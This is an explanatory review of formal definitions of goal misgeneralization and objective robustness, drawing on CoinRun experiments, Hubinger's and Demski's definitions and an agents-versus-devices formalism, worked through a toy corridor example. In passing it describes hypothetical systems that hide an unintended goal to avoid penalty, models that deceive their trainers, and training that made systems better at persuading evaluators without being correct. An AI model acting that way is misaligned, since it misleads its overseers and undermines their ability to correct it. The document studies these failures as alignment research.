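# Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization and objective robustness

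## What are these definitions meant to tell apart?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example is a game-playing program that learned to fetch a coin from the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. In the more familiar kind of failure, the program breaks down and gets stuck, acts at random, or dies at the first obstacle.

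Most people can easily see the difference in the coin game, but it is much harder to write a rule that sorts every case. Researchers have proposed rules based on a system's behaviour, the capabilities it retains, which policies are optimal for which goals, its preferences as distinct from its beliefs, or what its network represents internally. These rules sometimes classify the same case differently.

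### Policies, rewards and shifts

Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the arrangement as a loop. An agent (the system) gets an observation from its environment, picks an action, and gets a new observation in return. The rule by which it picks is its policy. A reward function scores each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

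V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here π is the policy, s₀ to s_T are the situations it encounters, a₀ to a_T are the actions it takes in them, R is the reward function, and E is the average over random outcomes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward function" and "goal" for the same mathematical object, a function that scores steps. One such function may be used to train a system while a quite different one describes what the trained system seems to pursue. The paper calls one complete layout of an environment a level. The training distribution gives the probability of each level during training, and the deployment distribution gives the probability of each level after training, which in laboratory work means during the test. A distribution shift is a difference between these two distributions.

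*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why a shift can matter even when a system did well in training. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but produce different behavior on the test data. Since the training score gives no reason to prefer either setting, the result depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and on luck, such as the network's random starting values.

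Their main example contains all the possible outcomes. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know at the start. During training, a second bot, the "expert", visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers then flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before, but it kept following the bot to the wrong spheres even though its observations included the mounting penalty. The intended behaviour would have been to follow the anti-expert at first, register the penalty, and then explore for the right order.

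The same agent failed in two ways under two shifts, so "goal misgeneralization" describes a policy under a particular shift, not a policy alone. An agent that does nothing or wanders in this world usually collects a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the anti-expert accumulates a large negative reward. Competence makes pursuing the wrong goal more harmful, which is the main reason to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

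The concern is greater for more capable systems. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that pursues a different goal but can foresee being penalised for showing it. Both would behave the same way in training, so a reward that favours only intended behaviour could produce either.

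### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun began as a test of ordinary generalization in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles that kill on contact. A program generates the levels from random seeds, so the supply is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels.

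That failure to generalize involved no distribution shift, since the training and test levels came from the same generator. It also could not show whether the agents were pursuing the coin or the right-hand end, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random spot within reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they mostly ignored the coin, collecting it only when they bumped into it. For comparison, the researchers also altered the contrast of the images the agents received, which caused a loss of capability instead.

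Results in the 2022 tests improved greatly when the team placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this prevented the failure, though their own 2025 experiments still find it under standard training when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. The CoinRun experimenters knew which two things to separate because they had designed the test around them, but designers who have not thought of the rival goal would not know what to vary.

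It is less clear what the agents were pursuing instead. A further test from the same project casts doubt on the natural answer, "the right-hand end". The agents' network has two outputs, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, about where the coin lies in training. But the policy took the agent through the wall in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. So the actions fit "keep moving right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall". Any definition that requires naming the unintended goal must account for this ambiguity.

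*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives evidence that agents outside CoinRun also behave consistently in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object and tested the scores on pairs left out of the fitting. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of those pairs, although nothing in the training had rewarded this kind of consistency.

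These were toy mazes, and many of the pairs had no intended choice for an agent to get wrong, so the result is about coherence rather than error. Still, coherent behaviour outside the training distribution seems fairly common, at least in agents like these.

### Four objectives and a change of name

The words "goal" and "objective" refer to four things in this literature. The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. The base objective is the reward or loss that training uses to select the system. The behavioural objective is the goal that the system's behaviour appears to pursue. If the system contains a learned search process, the mesa-objective is the goal which that process optimises.

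The last three terms follow *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In CoinRun, the designers want the agent to get the coin and reward it for getting the coin, so the intended and base objectives coincide. The behavioural objective is something like reaching the right-hand end of the level. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent has a mesa-objective, because a network could produce all of this behaviour from a set of reflexes, without any internal search.

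Designers can also make an earlier mistake by rewarding the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "goal misspecification" and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. Its example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Its example of goal misgeneralization is the moved coin. A system that exploits a misspecified reward does well on the reward but badly on what its designers wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on both in the test. Most of the definitions therefore assume that the intended objective equals the training reward, which rules out a faulty reward as the cause of the failure.

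The idea predates the term "goal misgeneralization". In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated "benign" failures, in which an agent stops being capable in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. A year later Hubinger and colleagues described systems whose capabilities might generalize while their objective does not. Their example was an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red are the same, so the two objectives lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. Their account was limited to mesa-optimizers, systems that run a search of their own, and so did not cover every system that pursues an unintended objective.

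The CoinRun experiments first appeared in a 2021 preprint, from a project that began at the AI Safety Camp research programme. The preprint used the phrase "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the team adopted it in the 2022 version of the paper. They said they wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon.

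### A corridor with a coin

CoinRun is too rich for anyone to work through by hand. A much smaller case allows an exact comparison of the definitions.

Suppose an agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered from −5 to 5. It takes exactly five steps, each one cell left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if it ends on the coin and 0 otherwise. In training the coin is always at 5, so the agent earns the reward only if all five steps are to the right. In the test the coin is at −5, so all five must be to the left.

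The example compares four policies. Seeker sees the whole corridor and goes to the coin. Right-walker wants the right-hand end and goes there wherever the coin is. Half-blind wants the coin, as Seeker does, but cannot see the left half of the corridor and assumes the coin is at 5 when it sees none. Breaker walks right when the coin is at 5 and otherwise picks each step at random. "Wants" and "assumes" describe how the policies work inside, which we can stipulate in an invented example but would have to discover in a trained network.

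| Policy | Training (coin at 5) | Test (coin at −5) | Expected reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | walks to 5, reward 1 | walks to −5 | 1 |
| Right-walker | walks to 5, reward 1 | walks to 5 | 0 |
| Half-blind | walks to 5, reward 1 | walks to 5 | 0 |
| Breaker | walks to 5, reward 1 | wanders at random | 1/32 |

All four earn the full reward in training, so training scores alone give a designer no reason to prefer one. In the test, Seeker behaves as intended, but Breaker breaks down. Breaker needs five left steps in a row to reach the coin, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. With probability 20/32, it finishes at −1 or 1, next to its starting point. It still does better on average than Right-walker, which never gets the coin. A low test score can therefore result from either breakdown or the competent pursuit of something else, and a definition needs some further fact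 to separate them.

Right-walker and Half-blind are hard to tell apart because they take the same five steps to the right in both training and the test. Right-walker wants the wrong thing, while Half-blind wants the right thing but is mistaken about where it is. A definition based only on their actions in these two situations has to treat them alike. One based on preferences and beliefs, or on the inside of the network, can distinguish Right-walker's wrong goal from Half-blind's wrong belief.

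An observer who has only the training and test records cannot tell whether Half-blind or Right-walker produced them. Putting the coin at 3, which neither training nor the test does, would distinguish the two policies. Half-blind would see the coin and finish there, by taking four steps right and one left, while Right-walker would carry on to 5.

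## What do capability robustness and objective robustness mean?

Test scores alone don't distinguish Right-walker's failure from Breaker's. Between 2018 and 2020, alignment researchers developed two terms to tell such cases apart. A system has capability robustness if it stays competent in new situations, and objective robustness if it still pursues the right goal there. To apply either term, an observer has to know the system's goal, and most of the problems with the definitions come from this requirement.

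### From one axis to two

Christiano separated benign from malign failures because he wanted guarantees about a system's worst behaviour. He doubted that anyone could rule out every mistake, but hoped that people could at least rule out the most dangerous kind. The failures he calls malign consistently work against human values, because the system is applying its intelligence to something else. Benign failures don't, and they threaten catastrophe only where the stakes are already high. They can still be serious, as when a system acts erratically because it meets something it can't handle, or when an attacker exploits it like any other security hole.

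Christiano also argued that a malign failure has to reuse parts of the network that were active in training. Training makes a part intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a network that fails competently must be using such parts under new conditions. The CoinRun result fits this argument well, since the agents ran past the coin with the same dodging and jumping they had learned in training.

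Christiano conceded that the line isn't always crisp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will tend to exploit the error. The original fault, poor prediction, sounds benign, but the result is a capable search working against the person. Christiano hoped the line would be sharper for "corrigible" systems, roughly those that let people correct them, but called this hope highly speculative.

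Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, suggested scoring the robustness of capabilities and alignment on separate axes, one for each kind of failure. Researchers usually treat robustness as one number, the difference between a system's performance on the base objective in training and its performance in new situations. With two axes, Right-walker would score high on capabilities and low on alignment, while Breaker would score low on capabilities. More robustness is then not always better, because if a system is going to pursue the wrong objective, its designers may prefer that it get totally confused.

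An advantage of the single number is that anyone can compute it, whereas Mikulik admitted that neither of the two axes had an obvious measure. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed measuring capabilities by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps the fresh system needs to catch up. This gives sensible answers in the corridor. Right-walker's behavior suggests a reward for reaching cell 5, and a fresh system that starts out moving at random needs some training to get there every time. Breaker's random steps suggest that every cell has the same reward, so a fresh system can match it with no training. However, the count would vary with the learning method, and it can be no more reliable than the inferred reward.

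Other commenters debated whether the two axes are separate. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. If an image classifier misreads a picture of a panda, one can always say that classifying pandas accurately was never its objective. A better candidate is a robot that plans by search. Its engineers wrote the reward function by hand, so they know its objective, and it does badly in new surroundings because the search can't find a good plan. The commenter who offered this example granted that one could still work backwards from the robot's clumsy behaviour to some other reward that it maximises perfectly, but replied that in practice people can often tell incompetence from a wrong objective. They can also run further experiments, such as fine-tuning the system (training it a little more) or changing its prompt. I think a trained network is a harder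 case than the robot, because nobody wrote its goal down.

### Hubinger's definitions

By 2020 researchers were using "inner alignment" in two ways. Some meant the whole problem of systems whose capabilities generalize while their objectives don't. Others meant only a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective of a system that runs its own search. Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, kept the narrow meaning and gave the broad one the name "objective robustness". His definitions form a family:

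| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Robustness | The agent does well on its base objective, including off the training distribution. |
| Capability robustness | The agent does well on its behavioural objective, including off the training distribution. |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |
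| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. |
| Inner alignment | The agent is a mesa-optimizer, and the optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. |

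Hubinger set mistakes aside by using the optimal policy, which is what the agent would do if it pursued its objective perfectly. Objective robustness therefore concerns which objective the agent pursues, and capability robustness concerns how well it pursues it. Hubinger explained impact alignment only in relation to people, so "impact aligned with the base objective" presumably means that the policy does nothing that is bad according to that objective.

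He chose the definitions so that they would support three implications:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The argument that inner alignment implies objective robustness is that a system which searches for ways to achieve a mesa-objective should also appear to pursue it, so its behavioural objective and mesa-objective should match. The converse fails, because a system with no internal search can be objective robust without being inner aligned. The two objectives may not always match, however. In a later discussion, a commenter pointed out that a person may have happiness as an objective and still frequently act against it.

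The second implication is that if the base objective captures what people care about, and the behavioural objective agrees with the base objective, then the behavioural objective is good for people too. Hubinger used this implication to classify some familiar worries. Training a model to maximise paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, because the objective is bad however well the model learns it. A model that deceives its trainers is trying to do the wrong thing, so it fails at objective robustness, and also at inner alignment if the deception requires internal search.

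The third implication is that an agent with both intent alignment and capability robustness will not cause a catastrophe. A published review of the definitions tested this with the case of an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher seems intent aligned and the result is a catastrophe, so the implication holds only if the researcher lacks capability robustness. The reviewer couldn't see in what sense that was true. One possible answer is that the researcher performed poorly on their own objective, because they wanted a good outcome and got a terrible one. But then capability robustness would require foreseeing every serious side effect of one's work, which is much more than staying competent in a new situation.

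Hubinger revised his definition of intent alignment several times. At first he required the behavioural objective to be "aligned with humans", and a commenter asked what that means for an objective as opposed to an agent. For example, a weak robot whose objective is to win at chess will just make good moves, while a stronger one with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger then redefined an intent-aligned agent as one whose behavioural objective is outer aligned, but his definition of outer alignment already mentioned intent alignment, and the commenter noticed that the two definitions were circular. The version in the table avoids this by referring to optimal policies. Under that version, the chess robot's objective is unsafe if the optimal policy for winning includes drugging the tea, even if the robot is too weak to think of it.

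Hubinger's definition of objective robustness concerns only the agent's goal, so an incompetent agent can fail to meet it too. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, 2021), from the CoinRun project, defines an objective robustness failure more narrowly, as a case where an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong objective. In Hubinger's terms, that agent is capability robust but not objective robust. People now call this combination goal misgeneralization.

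### Recovering the behavioural objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Hubinger took the behavioural objective to be what a perfect version of this method would recover from infinite data. The reviewer who raised the case of the AI researcher also complained that nobody had made clear what "perfect" means here, and wanted mathematical notation and precise definitions in at least one very simple toy model.

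Whether an agent can fail to be capability robust depends on what the perfect method for recovering its objective assumes about mistakes. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who worked on the CoinRun experiments, described this difficulty in 2021. If the method assumes that the agent never errs, it will recover an objective that the agent serves perfectly, whatever the agent does. That objective is little more than a restatement of the policy, and every agent is capability robust. If the method allows for mistakes, an agent can fail at its own objective, as Hubinger intended, but someone then has to decide which actions are mistakes and which express an odd preference.

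Less data makes this difficulty worse, but more data doesn't remove it. Many objectives will fit a system's behavior in a limited set of situations, and they may imply different behavior in the next one. If an observer knew what the system would do in every situation, they would already know whether it was safe, as Koch and Langosco remarked, and wouldn't need to recover an objective.

The corridor is simple enough to serve as the reviewer's toy model. A walk of five steps from cell 0 can end at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, so suppose the observer watches each policy many times with the coin at each of those six cells. The verdicts then depend on how the observer treats mistakes:

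| Policy | Objective if no action counts as a mistake | Verdict | Objective after removing mistakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | End on the coin | Robust in both senses | End on the coin | Robust in both senses |
| Right-walker | End at 5 | Capability robust, not objective robust | End at 5 | Capability robust, not objective robust |
| Half-blind | End on the coin if it is on the right, otherwise at 5 | Capability robust, not objective robust | End on the coin | Objective robust, not capability robust |
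| Breaker | End at 5 if the coin is there, otherwise anywhere | Capability robust, no clear verdict on the objective | End on the coin, or end at 5 | Not capability robust |

Both readings give the same intuitive classifications of Seeker and Right-walker, but they disagree about Half-blind. An observer who treats every step as deliberate will say it has a peculiar goal that changes with the coin's position, and will call its failure goal misgeneralization. An observer who knows that it can't see to the left will say that its goal is the coin and that it fails through lack of ability.

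Breaker is harder to classify. Random steps are optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up, so an observer who rules out mistakes has to conclude that Breaker is indifferent whenever the coin is away from 5. Breaker then does perfectly well at its own objective and counts as capability robust, even though the example uses it to model a breakdown. Whether it is objective robust is unclear, because Hubinger's definition assumes that there is one optimal policy, and with the coin at −5 every policy is optimal for an indifferent agent, including Seeker's and Right-walker's.

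Once the observer counts the random steps as mistakes, the only evidence about Breaker's goal is its walk to 5 when the coin is there, which fits wanting the coin and wanting the right-hand end equally well. In the test, Breaker is equally unlikely to end at 5 or on the coin, so it isn't capability robust under either goal. This is the result we want, but it depends on the observer deciding in advance that the random steps were errors. An observer could likewise decide that Right-walker wants the coin too but is bad at finding it. We can reject that reading in this example because we stipulated what Right-walker wants.

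The definition of capability robustness also leaves "well" vague, because Hubinger did not specify what score counts as doing well or which situations to average over. The choice of situations affects the result. If the coin were equally likely to be in any of the six cells, Half-blind would reach it half the time and Breaker about a third of the time, but in the actual test Half-blind never reaches it. The reviewer cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply, roughly, that no learner can do better than another across all possible problems. So any standard for doing well off the training distribution needs to limit which new situations count.

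### Goals or generalization?

In a newsletter comment on Hubinger's definitions, Rohin Shah wrote that he expected performance to rise smoothly as computing power, data and model capacity increased, with no clear break between capability robustness and objective robustness. He preferred to separate the two less sharply than Hubinger did.

Koch and Langosco traced this disagreement to two approaches to alignment. In the objective-focused approach, which they associated with Hubinger, designers first find an objective that is right in every situation, then make sure the model adopts it. In the generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Shah, designers first get the behaviour they want on the training distribution, then make sure the model behaves acceptably everywhere else. Outer alignment is a much smaller task in Shah's approach, because the reward only has to encourage good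 behaviour in situations that arise in training.

Koch and Langosco argue for the smaller task on the grounds that a reward function's scores for situations that don't occur in training have no influence on the model that training produces. In the corridor, suppose one designer rewards the agent for ending on the coin and another rewards it for ending at cell 5, and both keep the coin at cell 5 throughout training. The agents receive identical rewards at every step, so with the same random starting values both runs would produce the same policy. If that policy is Right-walker, it is objective robust under Hubinger's definition for the designer who rewarded cell 5 but not for the one who rewarded the coin. This difference matters if one cares what each designer wanted, but it depends on more than the trained agent, and nothing in the training process could have conveyed it to the agent.

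Koch and Langosco could find no exact boundary between capability and objective robustness failures, so they placed them on a spectrum. At one end the model becomes inept, and at the other it acts capably towards something its designers don't want. They acknowledged that one could describe the CoinRun result as a missing capability, since the agents never learned the general skill of pursuing the coin. But they thought it more natural to say that the agents had robust skills in avoiding obstacles and navigating levels and had learned the wrong objective. That seems right to me as a description of the videos, though it rests on judgement rather than a test.

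They also considered measuring capability against the base objective, which would avoid the need to recover a goal. But an incapable model behaves differently from one that achieves the base objective, so its behavioural objective will also differ from the base objective. Every capability failure would then also count as an objective failure, and the definitions would no longer distinguish the two.

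The generalization-focused approach still relies on some notion of goals. When Demski, another alignment researcher, asked how Shah could define "acceptable" behaviour without some notion of intent, Shah replied that he didn't hope to, and was happy for "acceptable" to mean that the system is trying to do what we want. He doubted, however, that real systems would contain a mesa-objective in the usual sense, such as a simple function that the network maximises. He also saw a practical advantage in acceptability, because designers can require it for only the inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, whereas a mesa-objective, as the term is normally used, has to apply to every input.

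### Demski's revision

Demski (2021), in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, stayed closer to Hubinger's approach but looked for the goal inside the system. The behavioural objective depends on what a system does, so a definition of intent based on it is about the system's effects. Demski argued that it is then hard to see why anyone should separate intent alignment from impact alignment.

Demski defines an agent as intent aligned if the optimal policy for its mesa-objective would be good for humans. He replaces capability robustness with "inner robustness", which an agent has if it performs well on its mesa-objective even off the training distribution. Inner and outer alignment then lead directly to intent alignment, which Demski thought would be easier to explain to beginners. This scheme leaves out objective robustness, which Demski regretted, but he kept a place for it in the generalization-focused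 approach. A follow-up a few days later redefined it there to mean that the behavioural objective generalizes acceptably. That definition doesn't require asking how the base objective would have scored situations outside training.

In the same follow-up, Demski questioned Hubinger's use of the optimal policy. Training seldom finds the optimal policy for an objective, and policies that score almost as well may behave much worse. An objective could therefore pass Hubinger's test even if the policies that training is likely to find are severely misaligned. Demski treated a good optimal policy as necessary but not sufficient for alignment, and did not define exactly what "aligned" means.

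Demski's revision resolves the corridor case that Hubinger's definitions left ambiguous. Suppose that Half-blind and Right-walker each plan their steps by an internal search, so that each has a mesa-objective. Half-blind's is to get the coin, and the optimal policy for that objective walks to −5 in the test. Half-blind is therefore intent aligned but lacks inner robustness. Right-walker's is to reach cell 5, which it does every time, so it has inner robustness without intent alignment. The observer no longer has to decide which steps were mistakes, but does have to find out each policy's mesa-objective.

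The drawback is that the definition covers only systems with a mesa-objective. One commenter agreed that intent shouldn't be defined purely by behaviour but didn't expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, and wanted the definition to allow for messier goals, such as competing internal representations and rules of thumb. The commenter argued that if intentional behaviour requires a mesa-objective, then even humans can't act intentionally. Demski's terms don't apply to Breaker, which has no search process in our description, and we can't tell whether they apply to the CoinRun agents without knowing whether those agents contain one.

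## How does the first formal definition separate a wrong goal from a breakdown?

Hubinger and Demski both define failure relative to a particular goal, which someone has to identify first. In the 2022 version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco and colleagues gave a formal definition that puts this step last. An observer first works out whether a system's behaviour in the new situation looks like the pursuit of some goal or like behaviour with no goal behind it, and only then estimates which goal it was.

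### Two explanations of the same behaviour

The observer starts with a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of what a system met and did in one episode. One possible explanation is that the system is an agent trying to maximise some reward function R. The other is that it is a device, a table that lists an action for each observation and has no goal. Before looking at the trajectory, the observer gives each reward function a prior weight η_agt(R) and each device d a prior weight η_dev(d). Each explanation also gives the trajectory a likelihood, meaning the probability that such a system would have produced it. Averaging the likelihoods by the prior weights yields two mixtures:

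p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues describe p_agt as the probability of the trajectory if the policy is goal-directed, and p_dev as its probability if the policy is not.

By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories it produces there. If the reward is low and the inequality goes the other way, the failure is a breakdown. An observer who starts with even odds on agents and devices will put the probability of agency at p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), so the inequality amounts to a probability above one half. The observer can then compare the candidate goals by their posterior probability, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

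η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The agent mixture can score higher in this comparison even though a big enough table can reproduce anything an agent does. A table has a separate entry for every observation, and each entry can vary independently, so the device mixture spreads its probability over a huge number of possible behaviours and gives little to any one of them. A goal determines the best action for every observation, so a few goals cover only a few behaviours, and each gets a large share of the agent mixture's probability.

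Whether an agent meets the low-reward condition depends on what someone decides the reward is in the new environment. In one of the paper's maze experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time. If the designers wanted lines, the test reward was low and the agent misgeneralized, but if they wanted yellow things, it did what they wanted. The definition also sets no threshold for "low".

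The first definition also has no clause about capabilities, so it has to use goal-directedness as a proxy for them. A later definition adds an explicit condition on what the system can still do.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed the framework in *Agents and Devices* as a mathematical counterpart to an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that we can explain a system by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that we use whichever explanation predicts it better. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The mechanical description of the network that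 picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes the network in a few words.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on trajectories in a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. Their devices chose among four moves based on their last move and the kind of cell in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ different tables. The method classified two systems as devices with near certainty: one that ran in circles for 25 steps, and one that went straight until it hit a wall and then turned. It classified a system that went directly to a balloon as an agent. It also classified a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because the route was hard enough that even an inefficient arrival was good evidence of a goal.

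The method allows for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action, chosen at random, with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the method averages over every value from 0 to 1.

Two of the test cases are relevant to failures. When the system moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was only 0.92, because neither explanation fits random movement well and the device explanation fit only slightly better. In the other case, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent only when Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal partway through; otherwise, the device explanation fit better. Langosco and colleagues left out this allowance, so their version could misclassify a policy that competently switches between two unintended goals as one that has broken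 down.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The candidate goals were every accessible cell, together with "wherever the goal is this time", and all had equal weight. The devices saw only what kind of cell they were facing, and all possible tables had equal weight too. The researchers then computed both mixtures for four types of trajectory:

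| Type | Rule for generating the trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random steps, unless the path crosses a memorised route, which it then follows to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
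| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the two middle columns means a better explanation. As the definition requires, a policy that heads efficiently for the wrong cell looks just as much like an agent as one that heads for the right cell, while the random walker does not.

However, the researchers generated the trajectories from a written rule for each type, not from trained networks. A shortest path to a fixed cell is a very clear example of goal pursuit, so the check shows that the formula sorts textbook cases correctly, but not how it would treat the CoinRun agents, which sometimes died or got stuck on the way to the wall. Over trajectories of up to 50 steps, the agent explanation fit better by 15 to 20 units of log-likelihood in three of the cases, while the device explanation fit the capability failure better by about 3. As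 with Orseau and colleagues' random walker, the breakdown counts as a device mostly because it is such a poor agent.

### The corridor by hand

The corridor is small enough to compute both mixtures exactly. Suppose there are two possible goals, the left end and the right end, with equal prior weight. For an agent that wants the right end, a step right is always the best step, even once it has too few steps left to arrive. It takes the best step with probability 1 − ε and the other step with probability ε. The likelihood of five steps to the right is then the average of (1 − ε)⁵ over all values of ε:

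∫₀¹ (1 − ε)⁵ dε = 1/6

For an agent that wants the left end, each of those steps is a mistake, so the likelihood is the average of ε⁵, which is also 1/6. The agent mixture is therefore 1/6.

Now take devices that see their own position. Five steps right pass through cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a table has a separate entry for each. With all tables equally likely, each entry is as likely to be "left" as "right", so the mixture gives the sequence (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The probability of agency is

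(1/6) / (1/6 + 1/32) = 16/19 ≈ 0.84

A device that receives no observations has only one entry in its table, either "always right" or "always left". If it also departs from its table at an unknown rate ε, its mixture assigns the sequence probability 1/6, the same as the agent mixture, and the probability of agency is 0.50. It would be 0.50 for any sequence of steps, because an agent whose goal is the right end and a device whose only rule is "go right" behave identically here, which makes the two mixtures the same function.

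Less purposeful sequences give lower results against the devices that see their position:

| Steps | p_agt | p_dev, device sees its position | Probability of agency | p_dev, device sees nothing | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, right, right | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.84 | 1/6 | 0.50 |
| Right, left, right, right, left | 1/60 | 1/40 | 0.40 | 1/60 | 0.50 |
| Right, left, right, left, right | 1/60 | 11/120 | 0.15 | 1/60 | 0.50 |

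The last row shows movement back and forth between cells 0 and 1, the corridor's equivalent of running in circles. Two table entries, "right at cell 0" and "left at cell 1", account for all five steps, while an agent heading for either end would have to make repeated mistakes to move this way.

These figures use Langosco and colleagues' assumption that a device has one random-action rate for all its observations. Orseau and colleagues gave each observation its own rate, which changes the device likelihood in the second row from 1/40 to 1/36 and the probability of agency from 0.40 to 0.375. The choice of what devices can observe matters far more, because it determines whether goal misgeneralization in the corridor can meet the definition.

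With devices that observe their position, the definition classifies three of the four policies as expected. Right-walker gets no reward in the test and has a probability of agency of 0.84, so it misgeneralizes. Seeker's five steps left also give it a probability of 0.84, but it gets the coin, so it does not misgeneralize. Half-blind takes the same steps as Right-walker and is classified the same way, even though we stipulated that its goal is the coin.

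The words "on average" can be read in more than one way, and the readings give different results for Breaker. With the coin at −5, Breaker produces each of the 32 possible sequences equally often. Devices explain 20 of them better, agents explain 10 better, and 2 are ties. If we average the logarithms of the likelihoods, the average is higher for devices by about 0.16. If we average the likelihoods themselves, the result is an exact tie at 1/32, because each mixture's probabilities for the 32 sequences sum to 1. Agents don't explain Breaker better on any of these readings, so it does not misgeneralize, but in any single episode it has almost a one in three chance of looking like an agent. Longer episodes would give stronger evidence. In a corridor long enough for ten steps, ten steps right would raise the probability of agency from 0.84 to 0.99, which makes the 0.9999 in the much larger gridworld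 less surprising.

With devices that see nothing, p_agt never exceeds p_dev and no policy can misgeneralize. Such devices are hard to dismiss as unrealistic, because those in the gridworld check saw only the cell they were facing. In the corridor that cell is nearly always empty, so a device of that kind would be close to blind. It would have trouble reproducing a route with several turns, which presumably helped in the gridworld, but it can easily follow a straight corridor.

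### Which goal, and how strongly?

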